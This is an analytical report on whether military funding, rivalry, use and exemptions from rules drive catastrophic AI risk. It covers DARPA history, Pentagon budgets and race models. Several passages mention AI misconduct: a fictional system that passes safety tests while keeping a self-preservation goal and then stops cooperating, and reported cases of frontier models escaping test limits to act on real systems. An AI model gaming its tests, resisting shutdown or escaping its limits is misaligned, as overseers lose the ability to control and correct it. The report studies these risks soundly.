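# Military funding and dual-use capability as drivers of catastrophic AI risk

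## What the claim says, and how military activity could lead to catastrophe

Armed forces buy artificial intelligence (AI) for logistics, intelligence analysis, cyber operations and weapons, and governments pay for part of the research behind it. Some people who study AI risk think this military activity is one of the main ways AI could lead to disaster. Others think the danger comes mostly from companies, which build the most capable systems for civilian customers before armed forces adopt them. A government's view on this would affect whether it first tried to reduce the risk from its own defence ministry or from companies.

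The Global Challenges Foundation (2025), a Swedish body that reports on threats to humanity, lists AI in military decision-making among its global catastrophic risks for 2026. It warns that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence, open command systems to cyberattack and make false alarms more likely, and that wars might become too fast for people to control. These risks come from how armed forces use AI, regardless of who funded the research.

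Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of millions of deaths, or of humanity permanently losing control of its future. Authors set the threshold at different levels, and their estimates vary with it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "catastrophic" only for harm that affects roughly a tenth of the world's population and from which humanity could recover, and "existential" for harm from which it could not.

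A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. The same model can write software, summarise medical papers and sort intelligence reports. This makes it dual-use, meaning it has civilian uses as well as military or harmful ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* describes AI as a general-purpose capability that is now part of biological research, cyber operations and military decision-making. Narrower systems can also be dual-use. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) recounts how researchers in 2022 changed an AI system for designing medicines so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, the system had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including the nerve agent VX.

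### Four routes

"Military spending is a main route to AI catastrophe" runs together four claims, each of which could be true while the rest are false.

- The funding route: military money creates AI capability that would otherwise come later or not at all. For example, a defence agency pays for ten years of research that no company would finance, and the results bring a dangerous system forward by several years.
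- The rivalry route: fear of another state's military advantage speeds up AI development and cuts the care that developers take. For example, officials hear that a rival army is close to a breakthrough and press a company to release a model before its safety tests are over.
- The use route: AI in weapons, targeting or command causes a war or widens one. For example, a warning system mistakes a training flight for an attack and an automated defence fires back.
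- The exemption route: dangerous systems escape safety rules because they are military. For example, a law obliges companies to test whether their models can help design pathogens, and a defence laboratory runs an equally capable model that nobody has to test.

Evidence for one of these routes is poor evidence for another. The funding route depends on what companies would have built, and when, without the military's money, and a large budget is not enough to establish that. A defence ministry could spend heavily on drones without speeding up the development of better frontier models. The use route could lead to catastrophe even if the ministry funded no research, for example if it bought a finished civilian model, connected it to a command system and started a war by accident.

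Rivalry can also lead developers to take risks without military money. Private investors might pay for everything while executives skip tests because ministers keep telling them that China is catching up. Evidence of this would be a decision to drop a test or hurry a release because of the rival. The Pentagon came close to giving such a reason when it wrote in its January 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*). (Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what people intend.) But the strategy covers the department's own use of AI, and it does not show that any developer trained a model sooner, or less carefully, because of it.

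These dangers also need different remedies. Cutting a research budget would do nothing about a model that advises a general in a crisis. A ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them, would not stop a race between laboratories. It would also not cover most military AI, which Maas (2023) notes is used for tasks such as logistics, training, communications and cyberwarfare.

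### The case that companies are the source

Critics of this claim argue that companies train frontier models with commercial investment, and that armed forces become customers later and provide a small part of the revenue.

Some of the best testimony for the "late" half of this comes from US national security practitioners. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 of them between April and July 2026, 87% of whom were current or former government staff. In open answers, respondents described a government that trails the state of the art by months and lacks the staff to check vendors' claims. About a quarter of the answers on what holds military AI back cited slow and outdated procurement. One respondent wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." The researchers recruited through their own professional networks, so the sample probably leans towards people who already think AI is important,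 and the answers are impressions, not a record of who paid for what. Still, respondents have little obvious reason to exaggerate how far behind their own side is, except perhaps to argue for a bigger budget.

If the respondents are right, the funding route to catastrophe looks weak for the present generation of models, but the route through military use does not and may even be stronger. Respondents also said that the government cannot independently test the systems it buys. Without such tests, it is more likely to put an unreliable system into a command post.

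Commercial AI development could also lead to catastrophe without military involvement. Hendrycks and colleagues give two fictional examples. In one, a company trains a system that learns to pass every safety test while keeping a goal of self-preservation. Customers come to depend on it too heavily to switch it off, and then it stops cooperating. This is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in a way people cannot correct. In the other, a biotechnology start-up shares a model with approved researchers, somebody leaks it, and an extremist group uses it to design a virus that kills millions.

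Real events support parts of both. The religious group Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800, so private groups with the necessary motive exist. They have lacked the skill, which a capable model might supply. As for companies losing control, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a series of incidents, revealed in July and August 2026, in which frontier models broke out of the limits their testers had set and acted against real computer systems. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, both disclosed cases from evaluations of their own models. Nobody lost control permanently, and the harm was far from catastrophic.

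*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that researchers have underrated AI-powered cyberwarfare, and that the usual accounts of loss of control are too vague to show how a catastrophe would happen. The complaint about vagueness was fair when the paper appeared, but it is less fair now that models have escaped their test environments and attacked outside systems. The point about cyberwarfare still holds, and those incidents arguably strengthen it, because an agent that can break into a company's servers by mistake can also do so on orders.

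### Where a military race fits among the sources of risk

Hendrycks and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, identify four sources of catastrophic AI risk: malicious use, an AI race, accidents inside organisations, and rogue AIs that people fail to control. Armed forces figure mainly in the AI race, which includes both an arms race between states and a commercial race between firms. In both, competitors take risks that none of them would choose alone.

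In Hendrycks and colleagues' account of the arms race, autonomous weapons let a leader attack without risking soldiers' lives, which removes one of the main political deterrents to war. AI also speeds up combat, and faster combat makes commanders rely on AI more, until people can no longer follow events well enough to make decisions. If both sides have automated their retaliation, a single false alarm can set off a chain of attacks before anyone intervenes. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a flash war, by analogy with the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another erased a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes. The market recovered quickly, which might not be possible after a flash war.

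To explain why leaders might accept such a danger, the paper uses a hypothetical choice between a 10% chance of human extinction and a 99% chance of losing a war. Suppose, generously, that building the weapon removes all risk of defeat. A leader who weighs each outcome by its probability would then build it whenever defeat seemed more than about a tenth (0.10/0.99) as bad as extinction. People who believe they are fighting for national survival could easily see defeat that way. If two rivals both reason like this, and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, and neither gains the advantage it wanted. The percentages are illustrative, so the example shows that rivals could fall into this trap but not how often real governments do.

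This argument is about rivalry and how AI systems are used, so it would apply equally if every system involved came from a company that had never taken a defence contract.

Hendrycks and colleagues add that the sources of risk make one another worse. For instance, a loss of control would be far deadlier if the AI already ran weapons. Grey and Segerie go further. They class autonomous weapons as misuse and treat race dynamics as a "risk amplifier" that makes every other kind of risk more likely and more severe. If that view is more accurate, the military share of the total risk can't be cleanly separated, because military activity can make a disaster with commercial origins more likely or more severe.

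### What researchers and forecasters have estimated

Surveys have nonetheless tried to estimate how much of the risk comes from each cause. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett contacted 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations in August 2020, and 75 replied. Respondents were asked to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. Three scenarios involved AI systems with the wrong goals: a single hostile system that quickly takes over the world, many systems that training has accidentally made seek influence, and systems that pursue easily measured targets while people gradually lose influence. The fourth was a war that AI had made worse, the fifth was deliberate misuse outside such a war, and a final option covered anything else.

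Respondents gave war about the same probability as each of the other named scenarios. The median answers for all five were between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Taken together, the three scenarios about wrong goals had a median of 50%. Respondents disagreed widely. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, while 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less. The typical respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

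The answers are dated, since respondents gave them before ChatGPT existed. They also cover less of the military question than the word "war" suggests. The scenario required deliberate human action as the immediate cause, so a flash war that began with a malfunction fits poorly. If a company lost control of a system it had rushed out for fear of a foreign army, respondents would presumably have counted that as AI takeover, and the results would not show the role of military rivalry. Clarke and colleagues advised readers to treat the results with caution.

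*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a newer and larger study, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds in late 2025. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21.0% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. They gave dangerous capabilities in AI systems 21.5% and competitive dynamics 16.6%, but the margins of error overlap so much that the order means little. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, so a huge cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. Like the earlier estimates, the figures for weapons and competitive dynamics don't isolate the military's part. The weapons category combines state weapons programmes with lone attackers who misuse ordinary tools, and competitive dynamics covers companies as well as states.

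The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* comes closest to ranking the possible causes. In May and June 2026, the institute asked its panel about the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put it at 62%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. But such an event could be thousands of times smaller than a catastrophe. For an AI-related disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, the median expert put the chance at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The published highlights do not break those figures down by cause.

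The same panel gave at most 1% for 2030, even with rapid progress, far below the 21% from Saeri and colleagues. Much of the gap comes from the threshold, which was roughly 800 million deaths for the panel and one million for Saeri and colleagues. Selection may explain some of the rest, since Saeri and colleagues' experts rated only the risks in their own fields and may worry about those risks more than most people do.

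The security practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues were concerned mostly about rivalry between states and the military use of AI. 54% expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, while 7% expected it to lower that risk. Their chief worry about military AI was that it would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders can handle. They also feared loss of control, and the median respondent estimated a 33% chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years.

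None of these surveys puts a number on the funding route or the exemption route. Evidence on those has to come from particular cases, among them research budgets, contract disputes, arms-control plans and laws, and cases are a better guide to rivalry and use as well, because they show what people did and not only what they feared. The same four questions apply to each case:

1. Did military money or military rivalry speed up AI, compared with what would have happened anyway?
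2. Did military use create the danger, or was it already there in civilian systems?
3. Could anyone have separated the military part from civilian progress?
4. Did the rules, where there were any, reach the armed forces?

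## What military money has paid for: Strategic Computing and the Pentagon's 2027 budget

The funding route matters only if military money bought AI capability that nobody else would have paid for at the time. Two American programmes, more than forty years apart, are a fair test of this. In 1983, when the private AI industry was small, the Pentagon's research agency began funding Strategic Computing, an attempt to build thinking machines. In 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for about $100 billion for drones and AI, when companies were already investing several times as much.

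### Strategic Computing, 1983 to 1993

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds long-range research for the American armed forces. Between 1983 and 1993 it spent an extra $1 billion on computing in the hope of achieving machine intelligence, according to *Strategic Computing*, a history of the programme by Roland and Shiman (2002). DARPA commissioned the history, but withdrew its support before the book was finished and never gave the historians full access to its files. The historians saw no sign of a cover-up, and they got better documents from former employees' garages and attics than from the agency. The book therefore probably has gaps, though it isn't DARPA's own version of events.

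Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, drew the programme as a pyramid. Shared infrastructure, such as a service that manufactured chips to researchers' designs, formed the base. Microelectronics, new computer architectures and AI software came next, in that order, with machine intelligence at the top. Progress at each level would feed the level above. The finished machines would carry out ten billion instructions a second and see, hear, speak and think like a person. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, tied the plan to Ronald Reagan's military build-up and to worries in Congress about commercial competition from Japan, whose government was paying for a rival "Fifth Generation" computer project.

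Cooper also wanted customers inside the armed forces. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes how Clinton Kelly, a DARPA engineer, helped outline three applications that Kahn's technology could plausibly support and that would interest the services. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, a review of the Roland and Shiman book, explains that each application had an intended customer.

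- The Autonomous Land Vehicle was for the Army. In 1985 a large test vehicle drove itself along about a kilometre of road at walking pace, and it went faster in later trials. DARPA ended the project in the late 1980s, when the vehicle was still nowhere near fit for a battlefield.
- The Pilot's Associate was for the Air Force. It was software to advise a fighter pilot on threats, tactics and failing equipment. It ran in simulators and never reached combat squadrons.
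- Battle management software was for the Navy, and it came closest to real use. The Pacific Fleet's headquarters tried an expert system, which is a program that applies rules taken from human specialists, to help decide which ships to reassign when one became unavailable.

Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme had some remarkable technical successes but never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised. Its managers dropped the weak parts, kept the strong ones and renamed the effort "high performance computing". *ARPA and SCI*, Gwern's review of the same book, calls the results mixed and suggests that many of the goals were premature. If that is right, it limits what military funding can do. A billion dollars and a national plan could speed up the development of better chips and parallel computers, but they couldn't produce AI that the hardware and methods of the 1980s did not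 support.

The AI projects lost much of their money before the end of the decade. Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who ran DARPA's computing office from November 1987 to September 1989, thought the agency should back technologies that were already gaining momentum, and he did not think AI was one of them. Companies that sold expert systems and specialised AI computers were failing at about the same time, so little private money was available to replace what he cut.

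Some computer scientists had opposed the programme from the start. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group formed in Palo Alto out of concern about nuclear war, published a critique by Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman in 1984. Ornstein knew DARPA, the programme's sponsor, well because he had helped to build its ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The three argued that AI programs fail in situations their designers did not foresee, that war is full of such situations, and that nobody could test the software realistically before relying on it. A worrying example was defence against nuclear missiles, which DARPA expected in its own plan to rely almost entirely on automated systems because people would be too slow. They also disliked the influence that military aims would have on university research.

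These objections were mostly about the use route. The critics worried more that the armed forces would trust unreliable AI than that DARPA would help produce capable AI too soon. They were largely right that the software of the day was unreliable, which is one reason so little of it reached the field. Because so little did, nobody found out how far commanders would have trusted it.

### Who paid for deep learning

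Today's frontier models are built with deep learning, which trains networks of simple computing units by adjusting the strength of the connections between them. Strategic Computing mostly passed over this line of research. DARPA's AI managers were mainly looking for a general-purpose expert system. Roland and Shiman mention that a revival of connectionist ideas, "the new connectionism", influenced Strategic Computing in the late 1980s but lost prominence before the programme ended.

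Another military funder, the Office of Naval Research, chose better. In the late 1950s it paid for Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network. Together with a private foundation, it also funded the 1986 paper in which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which is still the standard way to train neural networks.

Military money mattered less in the later history of AI research. Hinton moved to Canada in 1987, partly because he was reluctant to take Pentagon funding, and a Canadian research institute later supported him and his collaborators while neural networks were out of fashion. Yann LeCun developed networks that read handwritten digits at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. DARPA returned with a deep learning programme around 2010. But AlexNet, the image-recognition network that won over most of the field in 2012, came from Hinton's group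 in Toronto and ran on two Nvidia gaming cards. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind current language models.

Deep learning probably wouldn't have come much later without the Navy's grants, though this is guesswork. Several people worked out versions of backpropagation independently, some of them years before 1986, and the games industry and other businesses would have paid for faster processors anyway. The grants probably had some effect, because a small field loses people quickly when grants end. But a delay of a few years is more plausible than nobody ever training a large neural network.

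Removing only the military part of DARPA's computing work would also have been hard. Roland and Shiman write that the agency justified its projects by national security when Congress or the services forced it to, but in practice cared little about the distinction between military and civilian work. Much of what it paid for, such as parallel computers and chip manufacturing for universities, had no specifically military content. Ending the Pentagon's contribution to AI in 1985 would have meant ending a good part of American academic computer science or finding another funder for it.

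### The fiscal 2027 request

In April 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, published its detailed $1.45 trillion budget request for the fiscal year that began in October. Two items stand out for AI.

The larger request was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that tests drones and their control software and took over an earlier programme for buying cheap drones in bulk. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* put the request at $54.6 billion, about 240 times the previous year's $225.9 million. Of that, $1 billion was in the regular budget and $53.6 billion was in a separate package.

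The group's name suggests that this was money for AI weapons, but most of it was for other things. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the $53.6 billion into five parts:

- $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed systems for use in the air, on land, at sea and under water
- $14.4 billion for defences against other people's drones, including protection for more than 250 sites
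- $13.5 billion for a supply network that could keep autonomous systems running under attack
- $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy", the software and interfaces that let uncrewed systems work together
- $4.3 billion for staff, training and exercises

Only the $4.5 billion, about 8% of the total, is clearly for developing AI. Even that would pay for software to coordinate drones, which is very different from a general-purpose model.

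The purchases could still be dangerous. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as expecting hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year and millions in later years. An existing Army programme expects to get about 340,000 small drones for $1 billion, or roughly $2,900 each. At that price $16.9 billion would buy almost six million, although the request also covers boats and ground vehicles, which cost far more. Nobody outside the armed forces has much use for a drone that flies into its target and explodes, so this capability does depend on military money. Many such drones have human pilots, however, and are not autonomous weapons. Whether these weapons lead to catastrophe depends on how armed forces use them.

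The second item was a computing programme, the "AI Arsenal". DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion plan for hardened data centres that can handle secret material, and for the processors and AI supercomputers to fill them. The plan was meant to replace the scattered processor clusters that different parts of the Pentagon had bought for themselves. The Department of War's overview gives a larger figure, $46.0 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", and describes it in almost the same words. The smaller sum is probably part of the larger one, so adding them would count the same money twice.

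The AI Arsenal is the part of the request closest to frontier AI. The plan includes a "strategic training core", and with tens of billions of dollars' worth of processors the Pentagon could train its own large models. But DefenseScoop reports that it was asking for the machines while hurrying to build commercial models into its operations, so much of the capacity would probably go to running systems that companies had already trained. If chipmakers are already selling all they can make, a large government order also takes processors away from companies, at least for a while, without adding to the world's total. In that case, the AI Arsenal could slow commercial development slightly while speeding up military adoption.

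### What happened to it in Congress

Almost all of this money depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets certain budget measures pass the Senate by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes out of 100 that most bills need to overcome a filibuster. The administration put $350 billion of its defence request into a reconciliation bill that Congress had yet to write. The Congressional Research Service noted that this included nearly all the drone money, and the AI infrastructure money was in the same package. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said the administration chose reconciliation because the Pentagon would have longer to commit the funds, many of the increases were meant to happen only once, and technologies such as drones were changing quickly.

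Appropriators, the members of Congress who write the annual spending bills, disliked the plan. House appropriators called it "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complained that almost a year after Congress passed the previous reconciliation money, the Pentagon had committed only half of it. The committee also argued that steady annual budgets lead companies to invest in new factories in a way that one-off payments don't.

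The House bill gave the drone group $1 billion, the amount in the regular budget request. That was more than four times what the group had received the year before, but less than 2% of the total the Pentagon wanted for it.

The larger sum began to look doubtful in the autumn. On 14 October Hegseth appealed for about $50 billion of reconciliation money for autonomous systems. He was probably asking for the same $53.6 billion again, since the Department of War's overview shows that it was also reconciliation money, though Oliverio describes the two as separate. Later that month Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* that the start-up money for a planned Autonomous Warfare Command depended on the same uncertain reconciliation bill.

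The Republicans lost the midterm elections on 3 November. Brest (2026), in *Pentagon needs to 'rethink the budget proposal' following elections*, judged the full request increasingly unlikely to survive. On 12 November, President Trump urged Republicans to pass the $350 billion anyway, before the new Congress took office. Rainey (2026), in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, wrote that some Pentagon officials were by then reportedly working with congressional committees on a smaller budget, and that Senate Republicans had scaled back their reconciliation plans before the election.

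In November the Senate committee published a bill that moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into the regular budget, mostly for munitions, missile defence and fighter aircraft. *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the bill by Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, lists an additional $3 billion for the drone group, spread across the armed services. MeriTalk's account of the bill mentions the $46 billion request for AI infrastructure but reports no money for it.

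On 5 December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, said that the administration was not considering reconciliation for the following year because it would no longer have Republican-only votes. Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* reports that he still hoped to reach a defence total of $1.5 trillion through "different vehicles", so there is some chance that the drone and AI money will come back in another form. Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators' $1.07 Trillion Defense Bill Shifts $69 Billion From Reconciliation Request* reports that Congress had not settled the final bills and that a government shutdown could begin on 11 December.

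ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* reports that the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, has said it would also consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep funding cheap drones and autonomous systems. He was not speaking about data centres.

The appropriators' objections described here were all about procedure, timing and who controls the money, not the danger of the technology. Congress can influence the armed forces through its power to refuse funding, but in this case it held back the money without setting any safety conditions. Reconciliation would have weakened even that control. The Congressional Research Service points out that the 2025 reconciliation law lacked the usual explanatory statement linking each provision to particular budget lines, which makes it harder to follow what the money buys.

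### The sums beside company investment

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, or about $2 billion a day. Strategic Computing cost about $3 billion in today's money over ten years, which is what these companies would spend in a day and a half.

The two requests for 2027, $54.6 billion and $29.5 billion, total $84.1 billion, or about 11.5% of $730 billion. The $1 billion in the House bill is about 0.14% of the same figure.

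| Pentagon sum | Billions of dollars | Share of $730 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Drone group and AI Arsenal, as requested | 84.1 | 11.5% |
| The same, with the full $46 billion for AI infrastructure | 100.6 | 13.8% |
| Software for collaborative autonomy, as requested | 4.5 | 0.6% |
| Additional drone money in the Senate bill | 3.0 | 0.4% |
| Drone group in the House bill | 1.0 | 0.14% |

These percentages are rough. The company figure is for calendar year 2026, while the Pentagon's is for a fiscal year that runs to September 2027, and the department could have spread some of the money over several years. The top rows overstate the military's part in frontier AI because they include drones, which are not frontier models. The company figure also includes spending on ordinary cloud computing and Amazon's warehouses. If only half of it were for AI, the military shares would double. The comparison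 leaves out private companies other than these four, as well as Pentagon AI projects that do not appear in these two lines, some of them secret.

None of those corrections changes the order of magnitude much. The full request would have made the Pentagon a substantial buyer of AI hardware, though still well behind the companies. The amounts in the House and Senate bills would make it a very small buyer. Even the full request could not have paid for the frontier models of 2026, because companies trained them before any of the money was due to arrive.

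Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has estimated that AI makes up about 1% of the American defence budget. The Congressional Research Service puts the Pentagon's fiscal 2026 budget at $1.01 trillion, so 1% would be about $10 billion, or 1.4% of what the four companies plan to invest. Any such estimate is uncertain because AI is often part of a larger system. The software that interprets a fighter's radar, for example, rarely has its own line in the budget.

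Estimates of world spending are even less reliable. Market-research firms put the global market for military AI at around $10 billion a year in the mid-2020s. If Scharre is right, the United States alone spends about that much, so the firms either leave out a lot of government spending or define AI differently from him. Both figures are far smaller than commercial investment in AI.

China publishes its total defence budget with little detail, so researchers have had to estimate military AI spending from purchase records. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts from more than 66,000 records that Chinese military units and state defence companies published in 2020. It estimated that the Chinese military was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, which it judged roughly comparable with American military spending on AI. The estimate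 leaves out secret contracts, which would raise the figure, and it predates ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to current spending. Private money also paid for some of China's best models, such as those of DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund.

The AI companies' own finances are perhaps the best evidence of whether they depend on military money. The Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with OpenAI in June 2025, and agreements of the same size with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Anthropic's was to run for two years, an average of at most $100 million a year. In February 2026 the company put its annualised revenue at $14 billion, so the agreement was worth at most 0.7% of its sales. This leaves out government work that came through contractors and cloud providers, but that work would have to be many times larger to change the conclusion. The agreement's terms later caused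 a public dispute, but losing it would not have left Anthropic short of money to train models.

### Why a small share might still matter

A funder's share of total spending can understate its influence. A grant to a field that nobody else will fund may achieve more than a thousand times as much money spent after investors have begun competing to get in, and a reliable first customer can create an industry.

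Integrated circuits are the best example. According to the economist John Tilton, the American government bought the entire national output in 1962, chiefly for missiles and spacecraft, when the chips were too expensive for almost anyone else. By 1968 its share had fallen to 37%, because military orders had helped manufacturers lower prices enough for civilian buyers. All modern AI runs on descendants of those chips. On this view, the military made its largest contribution to AI decades before anyone trained a frontier model, so current budgets don't show it.

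This account is convincing as history, and the early Navy grants for neural networks fit it too. But it is weak evidence of what would happen if military funding stopped now. The government mattered so much in 1962 because it was the only customer. Frontier AI companies have plenty of customers, and nobody can withdraw the early grants now. The argument applies better to technologies that still have no civilian market, such as software for coordinating attack drones, where the 1962 pattern could repeat.

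Government credit is a better reason to distrust the percentages. The Pentagon asked for $20 billion to support loans by its Office of Strategic Capital, which lends to companies that make critical technologies. It says the money would be used with authority to lend up to $200 billion, or as much as ten dollars for each dollar of public money. It also described part of its drone purchases as an "industrial demand signal", meaning that the promise of orders should persuade companies to build factories. Loans and promised orders can move private investment without showing up as AI spending. But the loan programme is aimed at supply chains and industrial capacity in general, and its $20 billion was in the same reconciliation package as the drone money. That package isn't expected to pass, so suppliers can't borrow much against the promised orders.

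Washington's spending may also encourage private investors by showing that the government sees AI as a contest with China, but that effect would be evidence for the rivalry route.

Military funding could matter most for frontier models if private investors lost confidence. If AI revenue disappointed and companies halved their investment plans while the Pentagon kept ordering data centres, military money would make up a larger share of the total and might keep alive some frontier projects that would otherwise close. The one precedent counts against this argument, because DARPA cut its own AI spending when the AI market collapsed in the late 1980s.

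## The proposal for an American "Manhattan Project" for AI

In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a national programme to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI at least as good as people at every kind of thinking. Congress has not created the programme. The proposal is still a good test of the rivalry route, because fear of falling behind China could speed up AI development even if military budgets stay small.

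### What the commission asked for

The proposal appears in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of its annual report. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects American security. It can advise but has no money to spend. According to *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (2024), the commissioners approved the report unanimously and picked out ten of its 32 recommendations as particularly important, with the AGI programme first.

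The commissioners wanted a "Manhattan Project-like program", after the wartime effort that produced the atomic bomb. Their definition of AGI included surpassing "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. They suggested that Congress let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the secretary of defence give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before anyone else's. They did not name a sum or attach any safety conditions. The money would have gone to the companies that already build civilian models rather than to a separate military technology.

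The commissioners argued that whichever country leads in such technologies will tip the balance of power in its favour, and that China was developing AI for uncrewed weapons, military decision-making and propaganda. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, said that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change have often shifted the global balance of power.

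The chapter's findings on China were less alarming than its recommendation suggested. The United States led in AI models and computing power, and with its allies it led in advanced chips, while China was having "mixed success". None of the key findings mentioned a Chinese programme to build AGI. Supporters could argue that the United States should act before a rival catches up, and that public documents would not reveal a secret programme. Those are reasons to watch China closely, but they are weak support for a crash programme.

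The proposal's request for money was also strange. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts the cost of the original Manhattan Project at 0.4% of American GDP. Four American companies plan to invest more than 2% of GDP in 2026, though not all of it in AI. A government programme would have had less effect on how much the country spent than on who got chips first, how secret the work was and what it was for.

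### What Washington did next

The Trump administration has described AI development as a race but has not set up the proposed crash programme. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that the AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it "imperative" that America and its allies win. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project in his order. It is a Department of Energy platform for using AI in scientific research, and building AGI is not its stated purpose.

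In 2025, the commission instead proposed a national initiative focused mainly on quantum technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). None of the commission's main public proposals that year, as listed in the Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*, is an AGI programme, although one recommendation on advanced technologies, including AI, is classified.

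The idea returned to Congress in a milder form. In *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, North Carolina congressman Harrigan (2026) proposed using the annual defence policy bill to direct the Pentagon to "assess the value" of a centralised, highly secure AGI project under its own leadership. The amendment also calls for war games about AGI, plans to protect models from theft, and AI safety lessons for generals and admirals. Harrigan was still asking in June 2026 whether such a project would be worthwhile, which suggests that the original idea had made little progress.

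Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a country as racing if the wish to reach AGI first is the main motive for its AI policy. Such a country can be expected to avoid rules that slow its own developers and to try to slow its competitors. The administration has largely avoided such rules, but it has been inconsistent about slowing competitors. It repeatedly loosened export controls on AI chips and allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 to China under certain conditions. A government would be unlikely to do this if it were convinced that the first country to build superintelligence would rule the other.

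### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how even careful people can end up taking large risks in a race. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute published the paper.

In one model of an AI race, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. A team does not mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

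Suppose n teams are competing, and none knows its own capability or anyone else's. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. With enmity e, beating a rival is worth se to the team, so its expected gain is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, so its expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or stay at full safety if μ/(en) is more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50% even though neither team wants one.

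Now suppose the teams can see each other's capabilities, and team A has 0.8 while team B has 0.5. At full enmity, A can choose a safety level of at most 0.3, equal to its lead, without letting B overtake it. That gives A a score of 0.5, which B could match only by taking no precautions. The chance of disaster is 70%.

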